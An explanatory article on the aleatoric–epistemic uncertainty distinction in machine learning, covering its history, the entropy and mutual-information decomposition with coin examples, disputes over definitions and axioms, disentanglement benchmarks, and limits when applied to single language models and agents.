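# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in interactive language-model agents

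## What do "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mean, and how are they measured?

Statisticians, engineers and machine-learning researchers usually divide the uncertainty of a prediction into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. Before anyone tosses a fair coin, the chance of heads is one half, and this uncertainty is aleatoric because the outcome does not yet exist and no available information would settle it. Once someone has tossed the coin and covered it with a hand, the outcome is fixed. An observer who still answers "one half" does so only because they don't know the result, so their uncertainty is epistemic. The example comes from Scientific American's *The Problem with Failing to Admit We Don't Know*, which also contrasts a lottery ticket, where chance has yet to decide the result, with a scratch card, where the result is already under the coating.

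The widely cited survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) defines aleatoric uncertainty as variability in an outcome due to inherently random effects, and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty caused by a lack of knowledge. Even the best model of a coin flip can give only probabilities for heads and tails. Someone who does not speak Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle the question. The survey therefore equates epistemic uncertainty with the reducible part of total uncertainty and aleatoric uncertainty with the irreducible part.

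Each definition thus combines a cause of uncertainty (chance or ignorance) with a claim about whether the uncertainty can be reduced. The two fit together so naturally in the coin and dictionary examples that it is easy to overlook that they are separate. Real questions also tend to mix the two kinds of uncertainty. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) give the example of the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Whether bin Laden was inside was mainly an epistemic question, and the raid's propensity to succeed was mainly an aleatoric one. Whether the raid would succeed involved both.

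### From games of chance to machine learning

The distinction is about as old as the mathematics of probability. Hacking (2006), in *Duality*, a chapter of a history first published in 1975, dates the birth of probability to the decade around 1660. Christiaan Huygens published the first textbook in 1657. Within a few years, Blaise Pascal had applied the same reasoning to belief in God, Gottfried Leibniz was thinking of applying it to legal problems, and John Graunt had drawn statistical conclusions from London's mortality records. So from the beginning, people used probability both to describe chance processes and to grade beliefs. Hacking called it "Janus-faced" for this reason, and Understanding Uncertainty's *Two faces of probability* credits him with the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemological". The roots are the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge (Fowlie,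 2026, *It's all in your head*).

Understanding Uncertainty retells a puzzle from Pierre-Simon Laplace in which the two readings of probability give different answers. A person receives a coin and learns that it is biased, but not in which direction. If probability expresses belief, the probability of heads is one half, since the person has no reason to favour either side. But if probability is a property of the coin, the person knows only that it is not one half.

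Fowlie, a physicist, sides with the first reading. He imagines a program that prints a 0 or a 1, either by computing the 10,000th binary digit of pi or by drawing on a random source. Someone who cannot see inside the program is uncertain in both cases, and Fowlie holds that a probability always describes that person's rational degree of belief, whatever the cause of the uncertainty. The two kinds of uncertainty can still be distinguished on this view, but not from a single stated probability, so any attempt to measure them separately needs more information.

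Machine learning took the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" from engineering. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace them to risk analysis, where the journal *Reliability Engineering and System Safety* published special issues on them in 1996 and 2004. The distinction mattered to engineers, who mostly write "aleatory", because money spent on tests and better models can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, define the terms on this basis. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining models, and aleatory if the modeller foresees no such possibility. This is a weaker claim than the textbook one because it refers to a particular modeller's prospects rather than the nature of the world.

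Regulators also use this distinction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook on reactor risk, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), treats the randomness of modelled events, such as equipment failures, as aleatory. It treats doubts about the risk model itself as epistemic and sorts them into uncertainty about the model's parameters, its form and its completeness, meaning what it may have left out. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) shows that reliability engineers still treat the separation as critical to their analyses, but notes that the two kinds often coexist and interact.

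A few machine-learning researchers had borrowed the terms by 2012, but Bickford Smith and colleagues credit their popularity to Yarin Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis and two papers from the following year. The better known of these papers, *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017), defines aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations, for instance from a sensor or motion, which would remain however much data one collected. It defines epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about which model generated the data, which "can be explained away given enough data". When Kendall and Gal's network labelled the pixels of street scenes, aleatoric uncertainty was higher along the edges of objects and far from the camera. Epistemic uncertainty was higher on visually difficult pixels, including those of a footpath that the network failed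 to identify.

Kendall and Gal concluded that with very large datasets, aleatoric uncertainty is the more useful kind to model, since the data have already removed most of the epistemic uncertainty. But a system also needs to model epistemic uncertainty to detect inputs unlike anything in its training data. In one of their examples, a network that estimates distance from a photograph should be very uncertain about a featureless wall, and they class this uncertainty as aleatoric. A second photograph from another angle might reduce it, so it is "irreducible" only in the sense that more training data of the kind already in use would not help.

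### The standard measure

Learning theory makes the definitions more exact. A learning method chooses a predictor from a limited set called a model class, such as all straight-line relationships or all settings of the weights in a given neural network. A loss function measures how bad each error is. The Bayes risk is the expected loss of the best possible prediction from the information given. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten and each wrong guess has a loss of 1, the best policy is always to guess heads, and the Bayes risk is 0.1. No predictor can achieve a lower expected loss without further information about the toss.

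Hüllermeier and Waegeman call uncertainty aleatoric if it remains even when the predictor has the true probabilities of the outcomes. A trained model can do worse than that predictor for two reasons. There may have been too little training data to find the best predictor in the model class, and the class itself may not contain the best possible predictor (no straight line fits a curve). They count both shortfalls as epistemic, though more data of the same kind can remove only the first.

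Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that neither term is absolute. Both depend on a setting that consists of the inputs, the possible outputs, the model class and the probability distribution that generates the data, and changing the setting can turn one kind of uncertainty into the other. Suppose, for example, that two classes of object overlap when described only by weight, so that some objects could belong to either class. The uncertainty about those objects is aleatoric. If a further measurement separates the classes completely, that uncertainty disappears, but the learner now has a harder model to fit and needs more data.

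The usual yardstick for the amount of uncertainty is entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. To compute it, one multiplies each probability by its own logarithm, adds the results and reverses the sign:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 has 0.469 bits, and an outcome that is certain has 0 bits. Entropy is also the Bayes risk, meaning the lowest achievable expected loss, under the logarithmic loss, which is −log₂ of the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred.

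Entropy alone cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare an observer who knows that a coin is fair with one who knows nothing about the coin and considers every bias equally likely. Both predict heads with probability one half, so both predictions have an entropy of 1 bit. The observers differ in how sure they are of that probability, and capturing this difference requires several candidate models instead of a single averaged forecast.

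In Bayesian statistics, each candidate model has a weight that reflects how plausible it is given the data. Researchers can't compute these weights exactly for a neural network, so they approximate them with an ensemble, a set of models that receive the same input. They treat disagreement among the models as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. The models may be separately trained networks. Kendall and Gal use less computation by running one network many times with different randomly chosen parts switched off, a technique known as Monte Carlo dropout.

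One more quantity completes the set. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable is expected to reduce the entropy of another. The standard formula then reads:

**total entropy = average entropy of the individual models + mutual information between answer and model**

With *y* for the answer, *x* for the input and *θ* for the model, this is H(y | x) = E[H(y | x, θ)] + I(y; θ | x), where E is the average over the models. The left side is the entropy of the models' averaged probabilities. The average entropy on the right is the aleatoric part, because fixing one model removes all doubt about which model is right and leaves only the spread in the outcome as that model describes it. The mutual information is the epistemic part. It is zero when all the models give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge.

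Bickford Smith and colleagues attribute the use of this formula for the two uncertainties to a 2017 paper by Gal, Riashat Islam and Zoubin Ghahramani. The underlying idea comes from the design of experiments, where Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 to value an experiment by the information it is expected to yield. In that setting, a researcher can use the mutual information to choose the observation expected to provide the most information about the model.

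Suppose Laplace's biased coin favors one side nine to one, but we don't know which side. We then have two equally trusted models, one that gives heads a probability of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.1. The average probability of heads is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each model on its own has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so their average entropy is also 0.469 bits, which is the aleatoric part. The remaining 0.531 bits are epistemic.

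The same 0.531 also follows from how much a toss reduces uncertainty about which model is right. Before the toss, the two models are equally likely, so that uncertainty is 1 bit. If the coin lands heads, the odds become nine to one for the first model, and the uncertainty falls to 0.469 bits. Tails shifts the odds equally far toward the second model and leaves the same uncertainty. A single toss therefore provides 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about the coin.

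That toss also improves the forecast. After one head, the averaged probability of another head rises from 0.5 to 0.82, and the total entropy drops to about 0.680 bits. The aleatoric part stays at 0.469 bits, while the epistemic part falls from 0.531 to 0.211. With further tosses, the epistemic part approaches zero, and the forecaster learns the coin's bias but still can't be certain of the next toss. In this example, the formula agrees with the textbook definitions.

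If both models predict 0.5, the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is aleatoric because their predictions are identical.

| Probability of answer A under the two models | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |

All these figures are calculated from the models' own probabilities, without any check against the world, so the formula can't distinguish a gap in knowledge that the models share from chance. Suppose two models trained on no Swahili are asked whether "kichwa" means head or tail, and both give each meaning a probability of 0.5. The formula counts the whole bit of uncertainty as aleatoric, although by the textbook definition it is epistemic, because it comes from a lack of knowledge.

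Uncertainty can also be measured by variance instead of entropy. For numerical predictions such as distances, Kendall and Gal add the variance of the sampled predictions (epistemic) to the average noise variance that the network predicts (aleatoric). In the coin example, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.16 epistemic. For the same two models, the aleatoric share is thus 36 per cent by variance and 47 per cent by entropy. The epistemic part is larger by both measures, but the percentages are meaningful only relative to the measure used.

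The formula is harder to apply to language models. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company normally deploys a single trained network. With only one network, there is no disagreement to measure, so the mutual information is zero by construction and everything the model does not know is counted as aleatoric. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as small ensembles that share most of their weights, or repeated prompting of a single model. Another problem is that entropy computed over strings counts differences in wording as uncertainty, even when the answers mean the same thing, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. The usual remedy is to group the sampled answers by meaning before computing the entropy.

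### Agents, and how to judge their confidence

A language-model agent is a language model that converses with a user over several turns, retrieves documents, calls tools such as search engines or other programs, keeps a memory, and acts in an environment to pursue a goal. Its trajectory is the full sequence of its actions and observations. The kind of uncertainty an agent faces directly affects what it should do next. Lin and colleagues match an ambiguous request with a clarifying question to the user, and a missing fact with a search or with handing the matter to someone better informed. With only one overall uncertainty score, an agent cannot tell which of these responses to choose.

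Papers throughout this literature evaluate such scores by calibration and AUROC. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. For example, 80 per cent of the answers that a calibrated system gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case, such as a correct answer, above a random negative case, such as an incorrect answer. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

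A system can be well calibrated and have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If it is right 70 per cent of the time and always states 70 per cent confidence, its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't help identify the errors. If it states 99 per cent confidence for every correct answer and 98 per cent for every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, but it is badly calibrated because every answer given 98 per cent confidence is wrong.

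Researchers disagree about whether the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty suits interactive language-model agents. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the popular definitions contradict each other, and that both terms lose their meaning once an agent can ask its user questions. Defenders reply that the distinction holds as long as one states what information is fixed and what the agent can still find out.

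## Do the standard definitions agree with each other?

Kirchhof and colleagues describe contradictions between the standard definitions that arise even when no agent is talking to a user. Their review sorts the literature into schools of thought, six of which distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in different ways. The definitions can conflict even for a single coin, with every quantity calculated exactly rather than estimated.

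| Term | School | What the term refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Disagreement | How much the plausible models differ in their predictions |
| Epistemic | Number of plausible models | How many models still fit the data |
| Epistemic | Distance from the data | How far an input lies from the training examples |
| Epistemic | Remainder | Total uncertainty minus aleatoric uncertainty |
| Aleatoric | Best model in the class | The error that the best available model would still make with unlimited data |
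| Aleatoric | Noise in the data | The spread of outcomes for a given input, whatever the model class |

A seventh school follows Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen in letting the modeller choose the label. An online version of the review, ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, adds two groups who would rather sort uncertainties by their source or by the task.

### Two coins

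Suppose a learner has to predict the toss of a coin that has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The coin's bias, meaning its chance of landing heads, is either 0 or 1. A second coin has a bias that is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The learner gives heads a probability of one half for both coins, so the total entropy is 1 bit for each.

The standard formula splits that bit differently for the two coins. Each of the two models of the trick coin is certain of the outcome, so their average entropy is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for a binary outcome. The models of the unknown coin range from certainty (a bias of 0 or 1) to a full bit of entropy (a bias of one half). Their average entropy is ∫H(θ)dθ = 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28 bits of mutual information. If epistemic uncertainty is disagreement between models,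 the trick coin has more than three times as much as the unknown coin.

This ranking looks backwards if epistemic uncertainty means ignorance, since the learner has narrowed the trick coin down to two possibilities and knows nothing about the other coin. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) takes this view, describing epistemic uncertainty as higher when the learner's belief over hypotheses is less concentrated. One measure of this is the entropy of the belief about the models instead of the entropy of the predictions. If biases come in steps of 0.01, the unknown coin has 101 equally likely models and an entropy of log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits, while the trick coin has two models and an entropy of 1 bit. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) lists this entropy among several measures in use and finds no consensus on which is right.

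| Measure | Trick coin | Unknown coin |
|---|---|---|
| Total entropy of the next toss (bits) | 1 | 1 |
| Average entropy of the models (bits) | 0 | 0.72 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 1 | 0.28 |
| Variance of the bias | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| Entropy over biases in steps of 0.01 (bits) | 1 | 6.66 |

Distance from the training data doesn't rank the coins. A distance score depends on how many examples lie near the input, not on what the learner believes, so two untossed coins get the same score. Distance can also conflict with disagreement. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) note in *JUCAL* that confident predictions far from the training data may be justified if a modeller knows that the true relationship is linear on the log-odds scale. The plausible models would then agree at a point where the distance score is high.

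Heiss and colleagues favor the definition based on disagreement, and they illustrate its appeal with an analogy. Suppose a patient consults several doctors. They may all say the case is too unclear to diagnose, or they may give confident diagnoses that contradict each other. Averaging their opinions gives the same even odds either way. But if the confident diagnoses contradict each other, most of the doctors must be wrong, so there is something to find out. If the doctors are all unsure, they may be right that the case is unclear.

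### The axioms against mutual information

The most systematic case against disagreement comes from Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They set out six properties that they think any sensible measures should have:

- **A0:** Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are never negative.
- **A1:** Epistemic uncertainty is zero when the learner is certain which model is right.
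- **A2:** Epistemic and total uncertainty are at their maximum when the learner considers all models equally likely.
- **A3:** Epistemic and total uncertainty do not fall when the learner's belief spreads out around the same average. In a strict version, they must rise.
- **A4:** Aleatoric and total uncertainty do not fall when the belief keeps its shape but moves closer to even odds. Again, in a strict version they must rise.
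- **A5:** Epistemic uncertainty does not change when the belief keeps its shape but moves to a different average.

Mutual information breaks A2 because it is highest for the trick coin. Wimmer and colleagues find this especially awkward at the start of learning. Bayesian statisticians often use a uniform belief to represent having seen no data, and one would expect all the uncertainty at that point to be epistemic, but by this formula 0.72 of the 1 bit is aleatoric. Wimmer and colleagues don't dispute the mathematics, but conclude that mutual information measures conflict between models rather than ignorance.

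The axioms require the trick coin to have as much epistemic uncertainty as the unknown coin, although Kirchhof and colleagues read them as requiring almost none, since only two models are left. If we draw a bias from the uniform belief about the unknown coin, toss a coin with that bias, and replace the bias with 1 for heads or 0 for tails, we get exactly the belief about the trick coin. This replacement preserves the average for every bias. For example, a bias of 0.3 becomes 1 three times in ten and 0 otherwise, so its average stays at 0.3. The belief about the trick coin is therefore a more spread-out version of the uniform one, and by A3 it must have at least as much epistemic uncertainty. A2 allows no belief to have more than the uniform one, so the two must tie. The strict version of A3 contradicts A2, because it requires the more spread-out belief to have more epistemic uncertainty.

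Mutual information satisfies A3, although Wimmer and colleagues claim that it does not, and *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) repeats their claim. When a belief spreads out around the same average, the total entropy stays the same because it depends only on that average. The average entropy of the individual models falls because entropy is concave, so the mutual information, which is the total entropy minus this average entropy, must rise. Wimmer and colleagues' counterexample compares two beliefs with different averages (0.7 and 0.5), so A3 does not apply to it. Their remaining objections to mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty are that it breaks A2 and A5.

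### The replies

Andreas Kirsch, whom Kirchhof and colleagues count among the defenders of disagreement, debated this with Wimmer and David Holzmüller on Twitter in 2024. Alamri, Caprio and Brown later answered the axioms in detail in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026). They argue that one should choose a model and a loss function and derive the uncertainty measures from those choices, rather than choose the measures by axiom.

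With the logarithmic loss, the resulting epistemic term is the average divergence between each model's prediction and the averaged prediction. Both models of the trick coin are as far from the average as they can be, while many of the models of the unknown coin are close to it. Under this definition, how widely belief is spread over models matters only to the extent that it makes their predictions differ.

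Alamri and colleagues treat A5 in the same way. If the learner believes that a bias lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the mutual information is 0.027 nats (about 0.039 bits). Moving the range to 0.45–0.85 raises it to 0.030 nats (0.043 bits), because logarithmic loss gives the same difference in probability more weight near 0 and 1. With squared loss, disagreement becomes a variance, which does not change when the range moves. A5 therefore favors one kind of loss over another.

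The argument works less well for A2. Variance also ranks the trick coin above the unknown one (0.25 versus 0.083), and the same concavity argument gives that order for every loss function in Alamri and colleagues' framework. Ranking the unknown coin higher therefore requires measuring something other than disagreement between predictions.

Toure and Stephens argue that breaking A5 can be an advantage. Suppose half of a medical model's ensemble gives a rare disease a probability of 0 and the other half gives it 2 per cent. For a common condition, the two halves give 49 and 51 per cent. The variance is 0.0001 in both cases, although the first disagreement is over whether the disease is impossible or has a one-in-fifty chance. They divide the variance by twice the average probability to approximate each class's share of the mutual information. This gives 0.005 for the rare disease and 0.0001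 for the common condition, a fifty-fold difference.

They tested the measure on a system that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and passes uncertain cases to a doctor. Among the cases the system kept, scoring only the grades that need treatment reduced the risk by 34.7 per cent compared with mutual information and 56.2 per cent compared with variance. Some of this gain must come from singling out the dangerous grades, so the experiment is not a clean test of A5. But it shows that the choice of measure can affect which patients a doctor sees.

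### How much is there still to learn?

Much of the conflict over the coins disappears once we specify how many more tosses the learner will see. The first toss of the trick coin provides 1 bit, which is everything there is to learn about it, so later tosses add nothing. The first toss of the unknown coin provides only 0.28 bits about its bias, but later tosses add more. Six tosses provide 0.95 bits in total and seven provide 1.03, which is more than the trick coin can ever provide. With unlimited tosses, the learner would discover the bias exactly, gaining the full 6.66 bits if biases come in steps of 0.01.

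Mutual information with the next toss and entropy over the models therefore both measure the information in further observations, the first for a single toss and the second for an unlimited number. Both describe the coins correctly, and both are reasonable meanings of "reducible uncertainty".

The difference still matters for some decisions. Someone who can make only one toss should use the trick coin, both to predict that coin's next toss and to learn about its bias, but a score based on the number of plausible models would favour the wrong coin. Someone planning a series of tests needs to know that the unknown coin will take far longer. Even after 100 tosses with 50 heads, its bias could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.4 and 0.6. The difference doesn't matter to a gambler betting on the next toss now, because the odds are even for both coins.

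### A straight line through a curve

The definitions of aleatoric uncertainty conflict too. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a straight line fitted to curved data. To illustrate with numbers, let *x* be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let *y* equal *x*² plus random noise with a variance of 0.01. The best straight line is flat, at a height of one third. Its average squared error is 0.099, of which 0.01 comes from the noise and 0.089 from the mismatch between line and curve. More data of the same kind can't reduce either part, but adding an *x*² term to the model removes the 0.089.

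If aleatoric uncertainty is the error of the best model in the class, the entire 0.099 is aleatoric. Researchers who use this definition reason that epistemic uncertainty must vanish as data grows without limit, so whatever remains must be aleatoric. If aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data, only 0.01 is aleatoric, and the other 0.089 comes from a poor choice of model that someone could correct. Hüllermeier and Waegeman take this second view.

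Most of the epistemic measures don't include the 0.089. With unlimited data, only one straight line remains plausible, so there is no disagreement between plausible lines and there are no alternatives to count. Distance from the data is also small, because the examples cover the whole range. The measures that had very different values for the coins agree here, but they all leave out nine-tenths of the error.

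Defining epistemic uncertainty as total minus aleatoric uncertainty doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the result depends on how aleatoric uncertainty is defined. With a total of 0.099, an aleatoric value of 0.099 leaves 0, and a value of 0.01 leaves 0.089. Wimmer and colleagues find a related difficulty in calculating aleatoric uncertainty as total minus epistemic. Before anyone tosses a coin of unknown bias, ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both maximums are 1 bit, the remainder for aleatoric uncertainty is 0, even though the coin may be fair, in which case the true figure is 1 bit. They conclude that the difference is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues attribute such conflicts to using only two terms for a larger number of quantities.

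### When the label changes what people do

Alamri and colleagues show the same effect in an experiment where they knew the true probabilities. They generated points in two classes separated by a curved boundary, then trained a logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, and a neural network that could represent the curve. They repeated each training run 100 times. As they added data, the neural network's predictions approached the true probabilities, while the logistic regression settled at a fixed distance from them and stayed more uncertain than it should have been.

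They then varied the size of the neural network. With 20,000 training examples, the smallest networks showed the same excess uncertainty, and wider ones eliminated it. Someone who had only added data would have mistaken that excess for noise. With just 200 examples, however, the widest networks became overconfident, and a network of intermediate width came closest to the truth, so a richer model class helps only if there are enough data to train it.

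The experiment also raises a problem for defining epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data would remove. The neural network was overconfident when it had few examples, and more data made it more uncertain while bringing its predictions closer to the truth.

More complex models can have this problem too. In *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) trained an ensemble of neural networks on artificial data that had a complicated curve with almost no noise on one side and a simple curve with a lot of noise on the other. Neural networks are flexible enough to fit the complicated side, but regularization, a set of training techniques that favour simpler functions, kept these ones from doing so. Because the networks all made much the same error there, the ensemble's estimates for that side were high for aleatoric uncertainty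 and low for epistemic uncertainty, the reverse of the truth.

The ensemble's members all learn from the same dataset and differ only in their random starting points and the order of the examples. When Jiménez and colleagues also varied the dataset, training 10 networks on each of 20 samples, the predictions varied more than the ensemble's disagreement had indicated. So even researchers who agree to measure disagreement still need to specify which models to compare.

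This conflict matters more to a practitioner than the one over the coins. A team that reads "aleatoric" as "irreducible" will accept the straight line's error of 0.099, even though adding one term to the model would cut it by 90 per cent. If the team instead calls the error "epistemic" and takes that to mean "collect more data", it will collect data that cannot help. The team needs to know which remedy would work, and it cannot learn that from either label. Jiménez and colleagues recommend that people working on safety-critical systems test for systematic error separately, using data held back from training or expert knowledge, and treat any epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the uncertainty they could still reduce.

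## Can the two be told apart in measurements?

Even when researchers agree on how to define the two uncertainties, their estimates may not separate them. In the first large test, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) reimplemented nineteen methods for estimating uncertainty in image classifiers and compared them on thirteen tasks. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and repeated the experiments on the smaller CIFAR-10.

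Twelve of the methods give a range of plausible predictions for each image, as an ensemble does, so the standard entropy formula can split their uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. To check whether the two parts single out different images, Mucsányi and colleagues used rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On ImageNet it was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. Kirchhof and colleagues quote the range as 0.8 to 0.999 and count it as evidence that the two uncertainties can't be split exactly. (Michael Kirchhof is an author of both papers.)

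The benchmark also tested each estimate on a practical task. For epistemic uncertainty, the task was to tell normal photographs from corrupted ones that lowered the classifier's accuracy by 27 per cent. For aleatoric uncertainty, it was to predict how much human annotators disagreed about an image's label. Almost all methods had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with this disagreement. According to Kirchhof and colleagues, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar images and at predicting disagreement.

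The Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation, behaved differently from the other methods. It was the best detector of corrupted images and had no correlation with annotator disagreement. When Mucsányi and colleagues paired it with the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.15. They recommend taking the two scores from separate methods instead of splitting a single total uncertainty. But they had tuned the Mahalanobis score on corruptions at the same severity as the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity.

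Later results are mixed. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) used a different method for each kind of uncertainty, but the estimates were still highly correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for one Bayesian network. *HybridFlow* (2025) reports the lowest or nearly the lowest correlation among three methods on three regression datasets. It treats correlations closer to zero as better, which assumes that the two true uncertainties are unrelated.

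### Poor estimators or inseparable quantities?

That assumption is often false. Suppose we predict an instrument's next reading from the average of its last ten. If the noise has a variance of 1, the aleatoric part of the prediction's variance is 1, and the epistemic part, which comes from not knowing the true average, is 0.1. If the noise has a variance of 4, the two parts are 4 and 0.4. Across many such instruments with different noise levels, the rank correlation between the parts is 1. They are still different quantities, because averaging 100 readings instead of ten would cut the epistemic part to a tenth and leave the aleatoric part unchanged.

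A high correlation between the estimates is therefore a sign of failure only if it exceeds the true correlation between the two uncertainties. Mucsányi and colleagues argued that some correlation is unavoidable on ImageNet, because it contains relatively few ambiguous images and a classifier has less chance to learn about them. They estimated this correlation at no more than 0.45 and attributed the rest of the observed correlation to the decomposition formulas. On this reading, the two kinds of uncertainty are distinct but the formulas estimate them poorly.

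Kirchhof and colleagues anticipate this explanation and give two replies. The first comes from Gruber and colleagues, who found that even for a simple linear model, the formula for a prediction interval doesn't divide into a noise term plus an estimation term. However, this depends on how uncertainty is measured. In the instrument example, the variances add up (1 + 0.1 = 1.1), but the standard deviations, which determine the width of an interval, do not (1 and 0.32 combine to 1.05). The second reply, from Hüllermeier and colleagues, is stronger. A learner that lacks knowledge about an input also lacks knowledge of how noisy the outcome is there, so its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is partly a guess. This limits how well a learner can measure the two quantities on unfamiliar inputs, but they are still different quantities.

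Testing the estimators directly requires knowing the true values. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) takes the inputs of 13 real datasets and generates artificial outcomes from known random functions with known noise. It can then calculate which functions remain plausible given the training data, and compare the estimates of 17 methods with the correct answers on 312 tasks.

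Wizgall and colleagues report an average rank correlation of 0.42 between the true aleatoric uncertainty and the true spread of plausible functions. For all but one of the methods whose correlations they list, the correlation between the two estimates was within 0.15 of the true correlation. An ordinary ensemble of neural networks, for example, had a correlation of 0.36. The exception had a correlation of 1.00, so its two estimates gave effectively the same ranking. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that, by this measure, the entanglement is less severe than the ImageNet benchmark suggested.

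The estimates were much less impressive as measurements of the true uncertainties, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. The methods with the least entangled estimates were not necessarily the most accurate. All the methods tracked the spread of plausible functions better than they tracked the predictor's expected excess loss. This wider quantity, which Wizgall and colleagues prefer, includes systematic errors such as fitting a straight line to a curve. Measured against it, every listed method's estimates were more entangled than the true values, by 0.09 to 0.71.

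Wizgall and colleagues also question whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a good test of epistemic uncertainty. Methods trained on white wines had to recognise red ones. Red wines are chemically so different that even a plain distance score had an AUROC of 0.98, and the methods ranked much as they had in the main benchmark. When the comparison was limited to red and white wines equally far from the training data, the benchmark's two best methods dropped almost to chance, with AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.55, and ensembles ranked first. A good result on corrupted photographs may therefore show only that a method is good at detecting that kind of corruption.

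These tasks were all regression problems on tables of numbers, so the results do not refute the ImageNet correlations. They do show that the two uncertainty estimates are not always closely entangled.

### A single language model

A more basic difficulty with language models is that there is usually only one model instead of an ensemble. The average prediction is then that model's own prediction, so the mutual information in the standard formula is zero regardless of how much epistemic uncertainty there is.

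*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives two sentence openings where this matters. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so a model's uncertainty there reflects a missing fact. "Vänern is" has many natural continuations, and even a model with complete information would spread its probability over them. The formula counts the uncertainty as entirely aleatoric in both cases.

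No formula applied to a model's probabilities alone can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as the extra expected logarithmic loss from forecasting with the model's probabilities instead of the true ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Suppose a model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5. If both answers are equally likely, its epistemic uncertainty is zero. If one of them is always right, its epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so any score computed from them is also the same.

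The argument works for any prediction over *K* answers. The truth might match the prediction exactly, which makes the epistemic uncertainty zero. Or the right answer might be the one with the lowest predicted probability. That probability is at most 1/*K*, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least log *K*.

The same limit applies to semantic entropy, the entropy over sampled answers grouped by meaning, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023. Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times, and six answers mean Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne. The probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 1.30 bits. If all ten answers were worded differently, the entropy over the raw strings would be 3.32 bits.

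Semantic entropy is a sensible warning sign here because the question has one right answer and the model's answers vary. It fails if the model answers "Sydney" all ten times, because the entropy is then zero even though the answer is wrong. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that language models are prone to repeating the same wrong answer in this way.

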